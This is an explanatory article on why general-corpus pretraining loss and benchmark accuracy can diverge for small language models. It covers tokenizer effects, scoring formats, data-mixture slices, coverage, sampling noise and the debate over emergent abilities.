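# Why pretraining loss on general text can mislead about the task performance of small language models

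## What pretraining loss and benchmark accuracy measure

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by training it on a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They evaluate the model by its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text, and its benchmark accuracy, which is the share of questions in a fixed test that it answers correctly. The two usually improve together as models grow, so developers often use loss as a proxy for accuracy.

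That substitution is risky with small models, which here means models with anywhere from a few million to about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One small model can have a lower loss than another and still be worse at the tasks its developers care about. Benchmarks often can't show which is better either, because both models may score no better than random guessing. Developers train many small models mainly to decide how to build a large one, so a misleading comparison can affect the large model too.

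### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

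The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in twenty gives 3.0, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. For a text of N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token tᵢ and each probability depends on all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A loss of 3.0 is therefore a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 20 tokens at each step.

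Developers compute the average on held-out text, which they keep out of training because a model could otherwise lower its loss by memorising it. When the held-out text is of the same kind as the training text, the result is the general-corpus loss. The choice of text varies a good deal. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents from sources including web pages, books, Reddit, program code and Wikipedia. OpenAI recently published a loss trend for 13 of its models, measured on fixed test text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

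Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the total loss on a text is the number of bits an ideal compressor would need to store it using the model's predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore treats predictor and compressor as equivalent, and proposes perplexity as a measure that rival developers could share. Loss describes only the raw pretrained model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

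Because the formula divides by the number of tokens, it can mislead when two models use different tokenizers. Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long (a byte is about one letter of English). Tokenizer A cuts it into 250 tokens, and model A has an average loss of 3.0, for a total of 750. Tokenizer B cuts the same text into 200 longer tokens, and model B has an average loss of 3.6, for a total of 720. Model B gave the whole text a higher probability, even though its loss per token is higher. For this reason, *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) treats perplexity as meaningful only for a fixed tokenizer.

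The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

In the example, model A gets 1.08 and model B gets 1.04, so the order is now right. But bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) analyzes untrained models that give every token the same probability. Their per-token loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it is lowest for the smallest vocabulary. Their bits per byte on English web text is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000, because the tokenizer already captures common letter sequences even though the model has learned nothing. Bits per byte measures how compactly a model and tokenizer together encode text, but it is weaker evidence about which model has learned more. Comparing models that share a tokenizer avoids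 this problem, and most comparisons of small models within one project do so.

Training losses also can't be compared directly between models trained on different corpora, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point out that such models must be compared on a common validation text. Even then, the choice of text can favour models trained on similar text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks instead of loss to compare combinations of model designs and corpora from 2019 to 2025, accepting that the measurements would be noisier.

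### Scoring a benchmark

Free-form answers are hard to check automatically because the same idea can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes multiple choice as the most common way to avoid this problem. Because a pretrained model only continues text, the evaluator appends each option to the question, computes the probability that the model gives to that continuation, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

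Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question in two ways, which Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate with a science question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. In answer-text scoring, also known as the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "safety goggles", "breathing mask", "rubber gloves" and "lead apron". In letter scoring, the prompt lists all four options under the letters A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters alone. Answer-text scoring puts long options at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one. Many evaluators therefore divide each option's log-probability by its length in characters.

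The choice of format can change a score substantially. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-7B at 40.2% with answer-text scoring and 25.9% with letters. The much stronger Mixtral-8x7B did better with letters, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% for answer text. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) account for this difference in the rules of *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests. They say smaller pretrained models need the cloze (answer-text) format, while larger ones can handle lettered questions.

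Other benchmarks require the model to generate an answer. For benchmarks such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, a program extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with the reference. For programming benchmarks such as HumanEval, the evaluator runs the generated code and checks whether it passes a set of tests. Credit is normally all or nothing, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line scores the same as gibberish.

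Chance level is the score that guessing would produce. It is 25% with four options and 50% with two, whether the evaluator compares full texts or letters. For generated answers it is about 0%, because a random string almost never matches the right number or forms a working program. These figures assume even guessing, but a model that knows nothing may guess unevenly. When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models by letter on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, the models got 22.95% every time. They gave every letter the same probability, the scoring software broke ties in favour of the first option, and that option was correct in 22.95% of the questions. With answer-text scoring, such a model tends to favour the option with the fewest tokens. A score a point or two away from 25% therefore doesn't show whether a model knows anything.

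### Proxy models and the decisions they inform

Training a large model takes too much compute to repeat for every idea that might improve it. Developers instead test ideas on small proxy models and apply the conclusions to the target model, the larger one they intend to build. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × training tokens. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, compute increases with the square of the parameter count. A proxy with 150 million parameters then takes a little over 2% as much compute to train as a target with 1 billion.

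The most basic use of proxies is to rank corpora or settings. A developer trains one small model on each candidate corpus, picks the corpus that gives the best result, and assumes it would also be best at full size. Few developers find out whether it would, since they train the large model only on the corpus they chose. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They then checked the small models' rankings of the corpora against the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

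Forecasting requires predicting the score the target model will reach, not just a ranking. The developer extrapolates from several smaller models or from early checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), perhaps to judge whether the run is worth its cost.

Choosing among existing models is a different problem. It involves no proxy model, but the developer may still want a predictor that is easier to run than the real test, which can require human experts or specialised equipment. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) study all three decisions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. For this last one, they use 18 finished models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. These models differ in architecture, data and later training, so a measure that works well among near-identical proxies may fail here.

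### Judging a predictor

Researchers evaluate predictors with several measures, and a predictor that does well on one may not do well on another. Suppose four models have true benchmark scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and a forecast swaps the middle two, giving 30, 50, 40 and 60%.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) | Agreement between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical) | 0.8 |
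| Decision accuracy | Share of pairs that the forecast puts in the right order; a coin flip gets 50% | 5 of 6 pairs, or 83% |
| R-squared | Share of the variation in true scores that the forecast accounts for; 1 is perfect | 0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between forecast and true score | 5 percentage points |

A second forecast might be 10 points too high for every model. Its mean absolute error doubles to 10 points and its R-squared falls to 0.2, but it puts every pair in the right order. It would therefore always pick the better corpus, even though it couldn't be used to decide whether the target model will reach 60%. Magnusson and colleagues introduced decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, for this reason. Earlier work had mostly reported the size of forecasting errors, and nobody knew how small an error had to be for the resulting choice to be reliable.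 Their 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the benchmark accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of those pairs.

The true order of the corpora is slightly uncertain. Magnusson and colleagues found that when they repeated a 1-billion-parameter run with new random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy could be as much as 2 percentage points, so they averaged three runs to define the winner. Two corpora that differ by less than 2 points are close to a tie, and no predictor can be expected to separate them.

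Many papers report R-squared on the same points used to fit the curve. This measures how well the curve describes known models, which is an easier test than making a forecast for a new model.

### Why developers came to trust loss

Loss earned its place because it falls smoothly and predictably as developers spend more on training. Lourie and colleagues count this among the well-established results of the field, and trace it to work that includes papers by teams under Jared Kaplan in 2020 and Jordan Hoffmann in 2022. In its simplest form, which Magnusson and colleagues use, the relation is a power law:

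L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

C is the amount of computation used in training. E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and α set the height and steepness of the curve above that floor. If α were 0.1, ten times the computation would cut the loss above the floor by about a fifth, and a thousand times would halve it. A developer needs at least three small models to fit the three unknown constants, and can then use the curve to predict the loss of a far larger model.

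Benchmark accuracy is seldom as predictable as loss, and the standard method for predicting it adds a step. After forecasting the loss, the developer fits an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. The curve is flat near chance level while loss is high, climbs as loss falls, and levels off near the top. There is much less evidence for this conversion than for the power law. Researchers have since found models with nearly equal loss but clearly different abilities, and the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, eventually replaced general-corpus loss with a different indicator. These cases do not contradict the power law, which describes average prediction over a whole text rather than performance on any particular task.

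## What an average over all tokens leaves out

The power law predicts the average loss over the test text, with every token counted equally. A benchmark depends on a small part of that text, or on a kind of text that the corpus doesn't contain. The average loss can therefore be a poor guide to performance on the benchmark.

### Splitting the loss into slices

Divide a held-out text into slices, such as web pages, program code and arithmetic problems. If slice k makes up a share sₖ of the tokens, and the model's average loss on that slice is Lₖ, then the loss on the whole text is

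L = Σ sₖ × Lₖ

where the shares add up to 1. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) sets up the training loss in the same way, with each share as the probability of drawing an example from that kind of text. A slice therefore affects both the training and the final score in proportion to its size.

Suppose that text relevant to some task makes up 0.1% of the tokens, and compare two models:

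| Slice | Share of tokens | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other text | 99.9% | 2.500 | 2.505 |
| Task text | 0.1% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| All text | 100% | 2.5005 | 2.5045 |

Model B has a slightly higher overall loss, but its loss on the task text is lower by 1.0. Because loss is a logarithm, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives task tokens is e (about 2.7) times model A's. Over an answer of ten such tokens, the advantage multiplies to about 22,000. Model B would have the lower overall loss only if its loss on the other text were within about 0.001 of model A's. Even if model A predicted the task text perfectly, its overall loss would fall by only 0.003.

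Real models also differ in which kinds of text they predict better. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) compares designs with 1 billion parameters on Paloma, a test collection with 16 sources, and pools the results by token count. On C4, a corpus of web pages, one design has a perplexity of 42.33 and another has 43.75. On text from the forum 4chan, the first design has the higher perplexity, at 536.45 compared with 518.60. Both gaps are about 0.03 when converted to loss, so if only these two sources were pooled, the design that did better on the source with more tokens would look better overall. The figures come from a single checkpoint of each design, and gaps this small might not appear again in a second training run.

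Limited capacity can keep small models from learning rare slices of the data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats a well-trained model as the solution to a knapsack problem, in which a fixed capacity is allocated to lower the total loss as much as possible. A gain on a rare slice counts only in proportion to the slice's share of the data, so the best small model may devote no capacity to it. As models grow, the remaining gains on common text shrink, and at some size the best allocation abruptly changes to include the rare slice. Below that size, the general-corpus loss could fall steadily while the model learned nothing from the slice the developer cared about.

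### From the corpus average to the probability of an answer

A benchmark asks for an answer y to a question x. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the probability of the right answer as

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ(y | x) is the total loss on the answer's tokens when the question comes before them. If an answer has two tokens with losses of 1.0 and 0.5, its probability is exp(−1.5), or 22%. This formula resembles the one for pretraining loss, but the pretraining average covers every token in every document, and Du and colleagues observed that losses differ from document to document.

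The two quantities can differ even on a passage that contains the question and its answer. The total loss on the passage is the loss on the question plus the loss on the answer given the question. Suppose the question has 50 tokens, and a model's loss on each of them falls by 0.1 because it has learned how people phrase such questions. The total loss falls by 5.0, more than three times the entire loss on the two-token answer above, but the model is no more likely to answer correctly.

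In an extreme case from chemistry, Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested whether the models helped to predict properties of molecules. Over four passes through the training data, the loss of a model with 4.87 million parameters kept falling, both on the corpus and on the molecules in the test tasks. Yet when they froze the model and trained only a simple linear predictor on its output, results tended to get worse as the loss fell in 26 of 36 tasks. Adapting the whole model to each task worked better, but those gains levelled off early. This shows that a model can get better at predicting a task's inputs without getting better at the task. The result doesn't carry over directly to question answering, because these models fill in hidden symbols instead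 of continuing a text, and the properties never appear in the training strings.

Du and colleagues also point out that when the corpus contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer depends on how well the model generalizes to unfamiliar text. This may vary with factors such as model size, even when the training loss is the same. Such a question has a share of zero in the slice formula, so the corpus average is at best indirect evidence about the loss on its answer.

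### Changing the corpus changes the slices

Changing the mixture of texts in a training corpus changes a model's loss on each kind of text. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual way to study this, which is to train small and medium-sized models on many mixtures, then fit a function that predicts the held-out loss on each kind of text from all the mixture's shares. Two models trained on different mixtures can therefore have the same overall loss, even on the same validation text, while their losses on each kind of text differ.

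This matters for anyone who wants to convert general-corpus loss into a forecast for a task. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law links the two:

task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses reachable on the general text and the task, respectively, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) fitted such curves to more than 6,000 checkpoints, measuring task loss on the correct answer, given the question. Model size and optimizer settings barely changed the curve, and architecture and tokenizer usually had little effect, but changing the pretraining corpus changed it substantially.

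Two of their models show the effect. Both are Llama models (a common design) with 417 million parameters, compared after about 8 billion training tokens. One was trained on a version of the Pile (a corpus of varied sources) without copyrighted text, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

| Average loss on | Pile model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Pile text | 2.75 | 3.89 |
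| Held-out FineWeb-Edu text | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| Five validation texts, including these two | 3.41 | 3.58 |
| Correct answers on five benchmarks | 4.68 | 4.04 |

The Pile model has a lower validation loss than the FineWeb-Edu model but a higher task loss. It leads in validation only because the validation set includes Pile text. Without that text, its average loss is about 3.57, and the FineWeb-Edu model's is about 3.50. A curve fitted to Pile models would also have overestimated the FineWeb-Edu model's task loss, predicting more than 4.68 at a validation loss of 3.58 when the actual task loss was 4.04.

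### Coverage: whether a good answer is within reach

Developers rarely use a pretrained model as it is. They may let it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or reward it for correct attempts through reinforcement learning. Both methods need the model to produce a good answer now and then. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyze mathematically when pretraining makes that likely. They define coverage for a number of attempts N as

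Cov_N = Probability [ p_data(y | x) ÷ p_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

for a question and answer drawn from the data. This is the share of answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a small value is good. Loss is related to the same ratio. The average of its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the model's loss on whole answers minus the lowest loss that any model could reach. Loss thus reflects the average shortfall, and coverage counts the severe ones.

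A low enough loss guarantees good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (ln N − 1)

for any N above e. The trouble is that KL here refers to the whole answer, and it generally grows with length. Take answers of 1,000 tokens and a model whose loss is just 0.01 per token above the floor. Its KL is 10, and for 1,000 attempts the bound comes to 1.7, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 10% would take about 10⁴⁴ attempts.

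The paper's main theorem is more encouraging. It bounds the coverage of the model that best fits the training data. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the length of the answers, and part of it shrinks as N grows. Coverage can be good even when loss is terrible. For example, an answer that occurs once in 10,000 examples may be missing from a training set of 1,000, and the best-fitting model may then give it a probability of zero. That makes the expected loss infinite, but leaves only 0.01% of the data uncovered.

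Coverage determines how well repeated sampling works. In Best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers and an automatic check picks the best. If a model has a Cov₁₀₀ of 5% relative to a reference solver, Chen and colleagues' result implies that with about 920 attempts per question, its success rate will be at most 6 percentage points below the solver's. They also prove that whenever coverage is poor, Best-of-N falls short of the solver's success rate on some task by at least half of Cov₂ₙ.

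The guarantees rest on assumptions that small models may not meet. The main theorem requires that some setting of the parameters reproduce the data distribution exactly, which is unlikely to be possible for a model with a few million parameters. The theorem also covers only the best possible fit to the training data. Chen and colleagues prove that with plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method, the dependence on length can return, even in a simple linear model. They also assume that the corpus contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and that questions are distributed the same way in pretraining and afterwards. This last assumption leaves out the slice problem. If a task makes up 0.1% of the questions, a model could miss every answer to it and still have a Cov_N of only 0.001.

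Chen and colleagues also built an example in which coverage gets worse as loss improves. They trained a small transformer (the usual design for language models) to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs, the correct path followed one rule at each fork, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of graph. Midway through training it covered both rules well, but later its coverage got worse while its loss kept falling.

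A simplified version shows why. Suppose the model follows the common rule with probability q and the rare rule otherwise. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average loss per path from 0.69 to 0.33 and raises the share of graphs solved in a single attempt from 50% to 82%. But the share solved within five attempts falls from 97% to 94%, because the model now seldom tries the rare rule. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore give worse results if it gets five attempts.

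Coverage is linked less closely to success in reinforcement learning than to success in Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues do not prove that coverage is sufficient for reinforcement learning, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the answers come from a model that changes during training, so good coverage at the start may not last. Experiments do support a weaker claim, that with all-or-nothing rewards a model can fail to learn behaviour it produces too rarely at the start. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model with 7 billion parameters that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while one with 1.7 billion parameters that started at about 0.5% never did. Those two models differ in more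 than their starting probability, but training also failed when the researchers suppressed the quotation in a model beforehand. When the rewards gave accurate partial credit, Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviour they almost never produced at first.

Developers can't report coverage in place of loss, because coverage depends on the true probability of each answer in the data, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it counts how often each rival gives a real answer at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. It then selects the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing by lowest loss did.

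### When the slices improve together

Total loss still ranks models correctly, however small the task's share, if models with lower total loss also have lower loss on the task slice. That is plausible when the models learn from the same corpus and differ mainly in size or length of training, since a more capable model can improve on every slice at once. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 such models with one corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss performed about equally on 12 benchmarks, although on some of these performance stayed at chance until the loss was low enough.

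In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further, claiming that loss fully captures capability as long as the data stays fixed. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues and add their own check, in which small models with two different architectures followed the same trend of benchmark accuracy against loss. But "fully" is too strong, because two of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a Llama and a Mamba (a quite different architecture), had the same loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that corpus but task losses of 4.04 and 3.88. This gap of 0.16 is much smaller than the 0.64 between the two corpora above. The graph experiment is a more serious exception, since loss and coverage stopped moving together within a single training run on a fixed mixture.

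Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and accuracy, and they limit their method to improving models on a fixed corpus. That excludes the most basic use of proxy models, which is choosing between corpora. Even with fixed data, they recommend checking on a few tasks that accuracy still follows loss. The check works only on tasks easy enough for small models to score above chance, such as the easier part of ARC.

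## Why small models score near chance

Small models often score close to chance on benchmarks, where differences between scores mean little, so a developer who doesn't trust general-corpus loss can't always rely on benchmark scores instead. One cause is that evaluators discard a lot of information when they turn a model's probabilities into a score. Another may be that some abilities are absent until a model is good enough, which researchers have debated since 2022.

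### From the loss on an answer to a score

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator starts with the model's loss on the right option and ends with a score of 0 or 1. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the calculation into steps:

1. Convert the loss into a probability, which is the right option's probability among all possible continuations.
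2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
3. Award 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

Step 1 loses nothing, because a lower loss always means a higher probability. Step 2 brings in the wrong options, whose probabilities also change from model to model. Step 3 keeps only the identity of the leading option. Here are three models answering the same question:

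| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Probability of each of the other two options | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right option | 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| Right option's share of the four | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model B gives the right option twice the probability that model A does, so its loss is 0.69 lower. Both score zero because they still give a wrong option a higher probability than the right one. Model C has the highest loss of the three but is the only one that answers correctly.

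Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how much each step weakens the relationship between score and training compute, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed compute across a family. On the harder part of ARC, the log-probability of the right option had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After step 2, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and after step 3 even fewer did. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

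The probabilities a model gives to wrong options don't average out over a whole test. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, and incorrectly when all of it is on one. At any given probability for the right option, the total probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A developer forecasting accuracy would therefore also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options for each question, and nobody has shown that such forecasts remain accurate at larger scale.

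These correlations measure how predictable a score is, not how well it reflects ability. The probability of the right option can rise even when the model has not become better at answering the question. For example, a model might learn only that one of the four option letters should come next, and raise the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.24. Its loss on the right letter then falls from 4.6 to 1.4, while its accuracy stays at chance, correctly reflecting that it has learned nothing about the question.

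### Answers with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring is hardest on long answers. If an answer has L steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p to the power L. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use this formula with tokens as the steps. For 20 steps it gives:

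| Success per step | Loss per step | Expected number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |

When a problem takes 20 steps and every step must be right, raising the share of correct steps from 0.70 to 0.80 raises accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 24 points. A small model can therefore improve a great deal while its score barely changes. The test set of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, has 1,319 questions. If each needed 20 steps, a model that got 70% of steps right would be expected to solve about one of them.

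The formula is only a rough guide, because steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of steps on half the questions and 62% on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 80%, as in the second row, but its accuracy would be about 33% instead of 1.2%, because it would solve two thirds of the easy half. A small model is likely to score near zero on a benchmark only if nearly all the questions are hard for it.

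### Too few questions

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. With n questions and a true success rate of p, its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 3% on 500 questions, the size of the mathematics test MATH500, has 15 right answers and a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its true rate could easily be between 1.5 and 4.5%. If another model got 25 right, or 5%, it would lead by about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in nine by luck alone. On a four-option test of the same size, the standard error at chance level is 1.9 points, and halving that error would take four times as many questions.

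A score of zero is especially uninformative. A model with a true success rate of 0.08% would have about a two in three chance of getting all 500 questions on a test wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) generated extra questions for two arithmetic tasks and found that even the smallest of their models, which had seemed unable to do them, scored above chance. Another approach is to sample more answers to each question. Patel and colleagues cite PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one passes and can therefore measure very low success rates. They report that it makes a larger model's chance of solving a given question predictable from small models. It requires many samples where it is most needed, because a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 needs about 10,000 attempts to succeed once.

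Even with more questions, careful rewording of the prompt can move a score a little. Gu and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions. It scored 40.4% with their standard prompt, and between 37.6% and 39.4% when they changed the prompt's wording, its worked examples or both. Scores also vary between checkpoints of a single training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes the ratio of the spread of scores among different models to this variation as a sign of whether a small-scale ranking will hold at larger scale. In its example of models trained on different corpora, scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, are too close together to be of much use, and scores on the harder part of ARC are too noisy.

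### Letters and full-text options

Much of the chance-level performance on multiple-choice tests comes from the answer format. In letter scoring, the model has to work out which option is right, link it to the letter beside it, and make that letter more probable than the other three. In full-text scoring, it only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which is much closer to what it does in pretraining. Gu and colleagues tested 15 pretrained models in both formats, giving each prompt five worked examples. These are some of their results on the easier part of ARC, in percent:

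| Model | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.4 | 68.3 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0 | 78.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7 | 89.6 |

Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B both score near chance when they are scored on answer letters, but Falcon-7B leads by 17 points when they are scored on the full text of the answers. Size doesn't fully determine which models can use letters, since StableLM2-1.6B can and the much larger Falcon-7B can't. The newer version of OLMo-7B beats the older one by under 3 points with full text, so most of its much larger gain with letters came from handling the format better rather than knowing more science.

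On MMLU, the newer OLMo-7B scored at chance when answering by letter until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, though its scores based on the full text of the answers were already informative before then. A proxy with 1 billion parameters, trained at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, gets only 20 billion tokens. The 400 billion figure comes from one model and one corpus, but a proxy that small is unlikely to have learned to answer by letter.

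Full-text scoring can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it understates the ability of strong models such as Llama3-70B. Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard therefore tests each model with both full-text and letter answers and keeps the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of OLMo models, follows this rule except on MMLU, where it uses only letters because all the models it compares do much better with them. Keeping the higher score is sensible for comparing finished models, but it makes forecasting harder because a small model's score may come from one format and a large model's from the other, and a curve through both would mix two measurements.

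### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues published their comparison of models with equal loss in March 2024. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The shared corpus had four English tokens for every Chinese one. The 12 tasks were six kinds of test in both languages:

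| Kind of test | English | Chinese | Scores as loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rose smoothly from the start |
| Plausible continuations | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rose smoothly from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rose smoothly from the start |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rose smoothly from the start |
| Examination questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |
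| Mathematics word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |

Models of different sizes scored nearly the same when their losses were equal. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, Du and colleagues couldn't tell the sizes apart by their TriviaQA scores. When they plotted scores against training compute instead, the sizes separated on most tasks. The rank correlation between loss and score was an almost perfect −0.996 on TriviaQA (negative because scores rise as loss falls). It was weaker on MMLU, at −0.80, because much of the curve was flat. Published results for two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, also fell on common curves, except for the early part of the largest LLaMA run.

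Loss alone predicted performance on eight of the 12 tasks. But none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the other four, so those scores couldn't have been used to choose among them. The 2.2 figure is specific to this corpus and tokenizer.

Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are simply harder. They point out that RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions, with prompts similar to MMLU's, yet its scores rose from the start. RACE differs in supplying an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge up to professional level.

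### The dispute over emergence

This pattern is called emergence. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Wei catalogued 137 examples. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as abilities that appear only in models with lower loss.

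Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many reported cases of emergence, in which an ability appears suddenly as models grow, were artefacts of scoring. If the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the probability of getting every token in a long answer right can stay near zero and then rise sharply. They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers rose abruptly with size, but the improvement was gradual when they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them. They also produced apparent emergence in small image classifiers, which improved gradually when scored on single images but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for labelling several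 images in a row correctly.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the reported cases. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match with a reference answer. This suggests that the choice of measure matters, but the percentage would also be high if most of the tasks used those two measures. The GPT-3 result is better evidence because the outputs stay the same and only the scoring changes, though four models are too few to rule out a jump somewhere between two of them.

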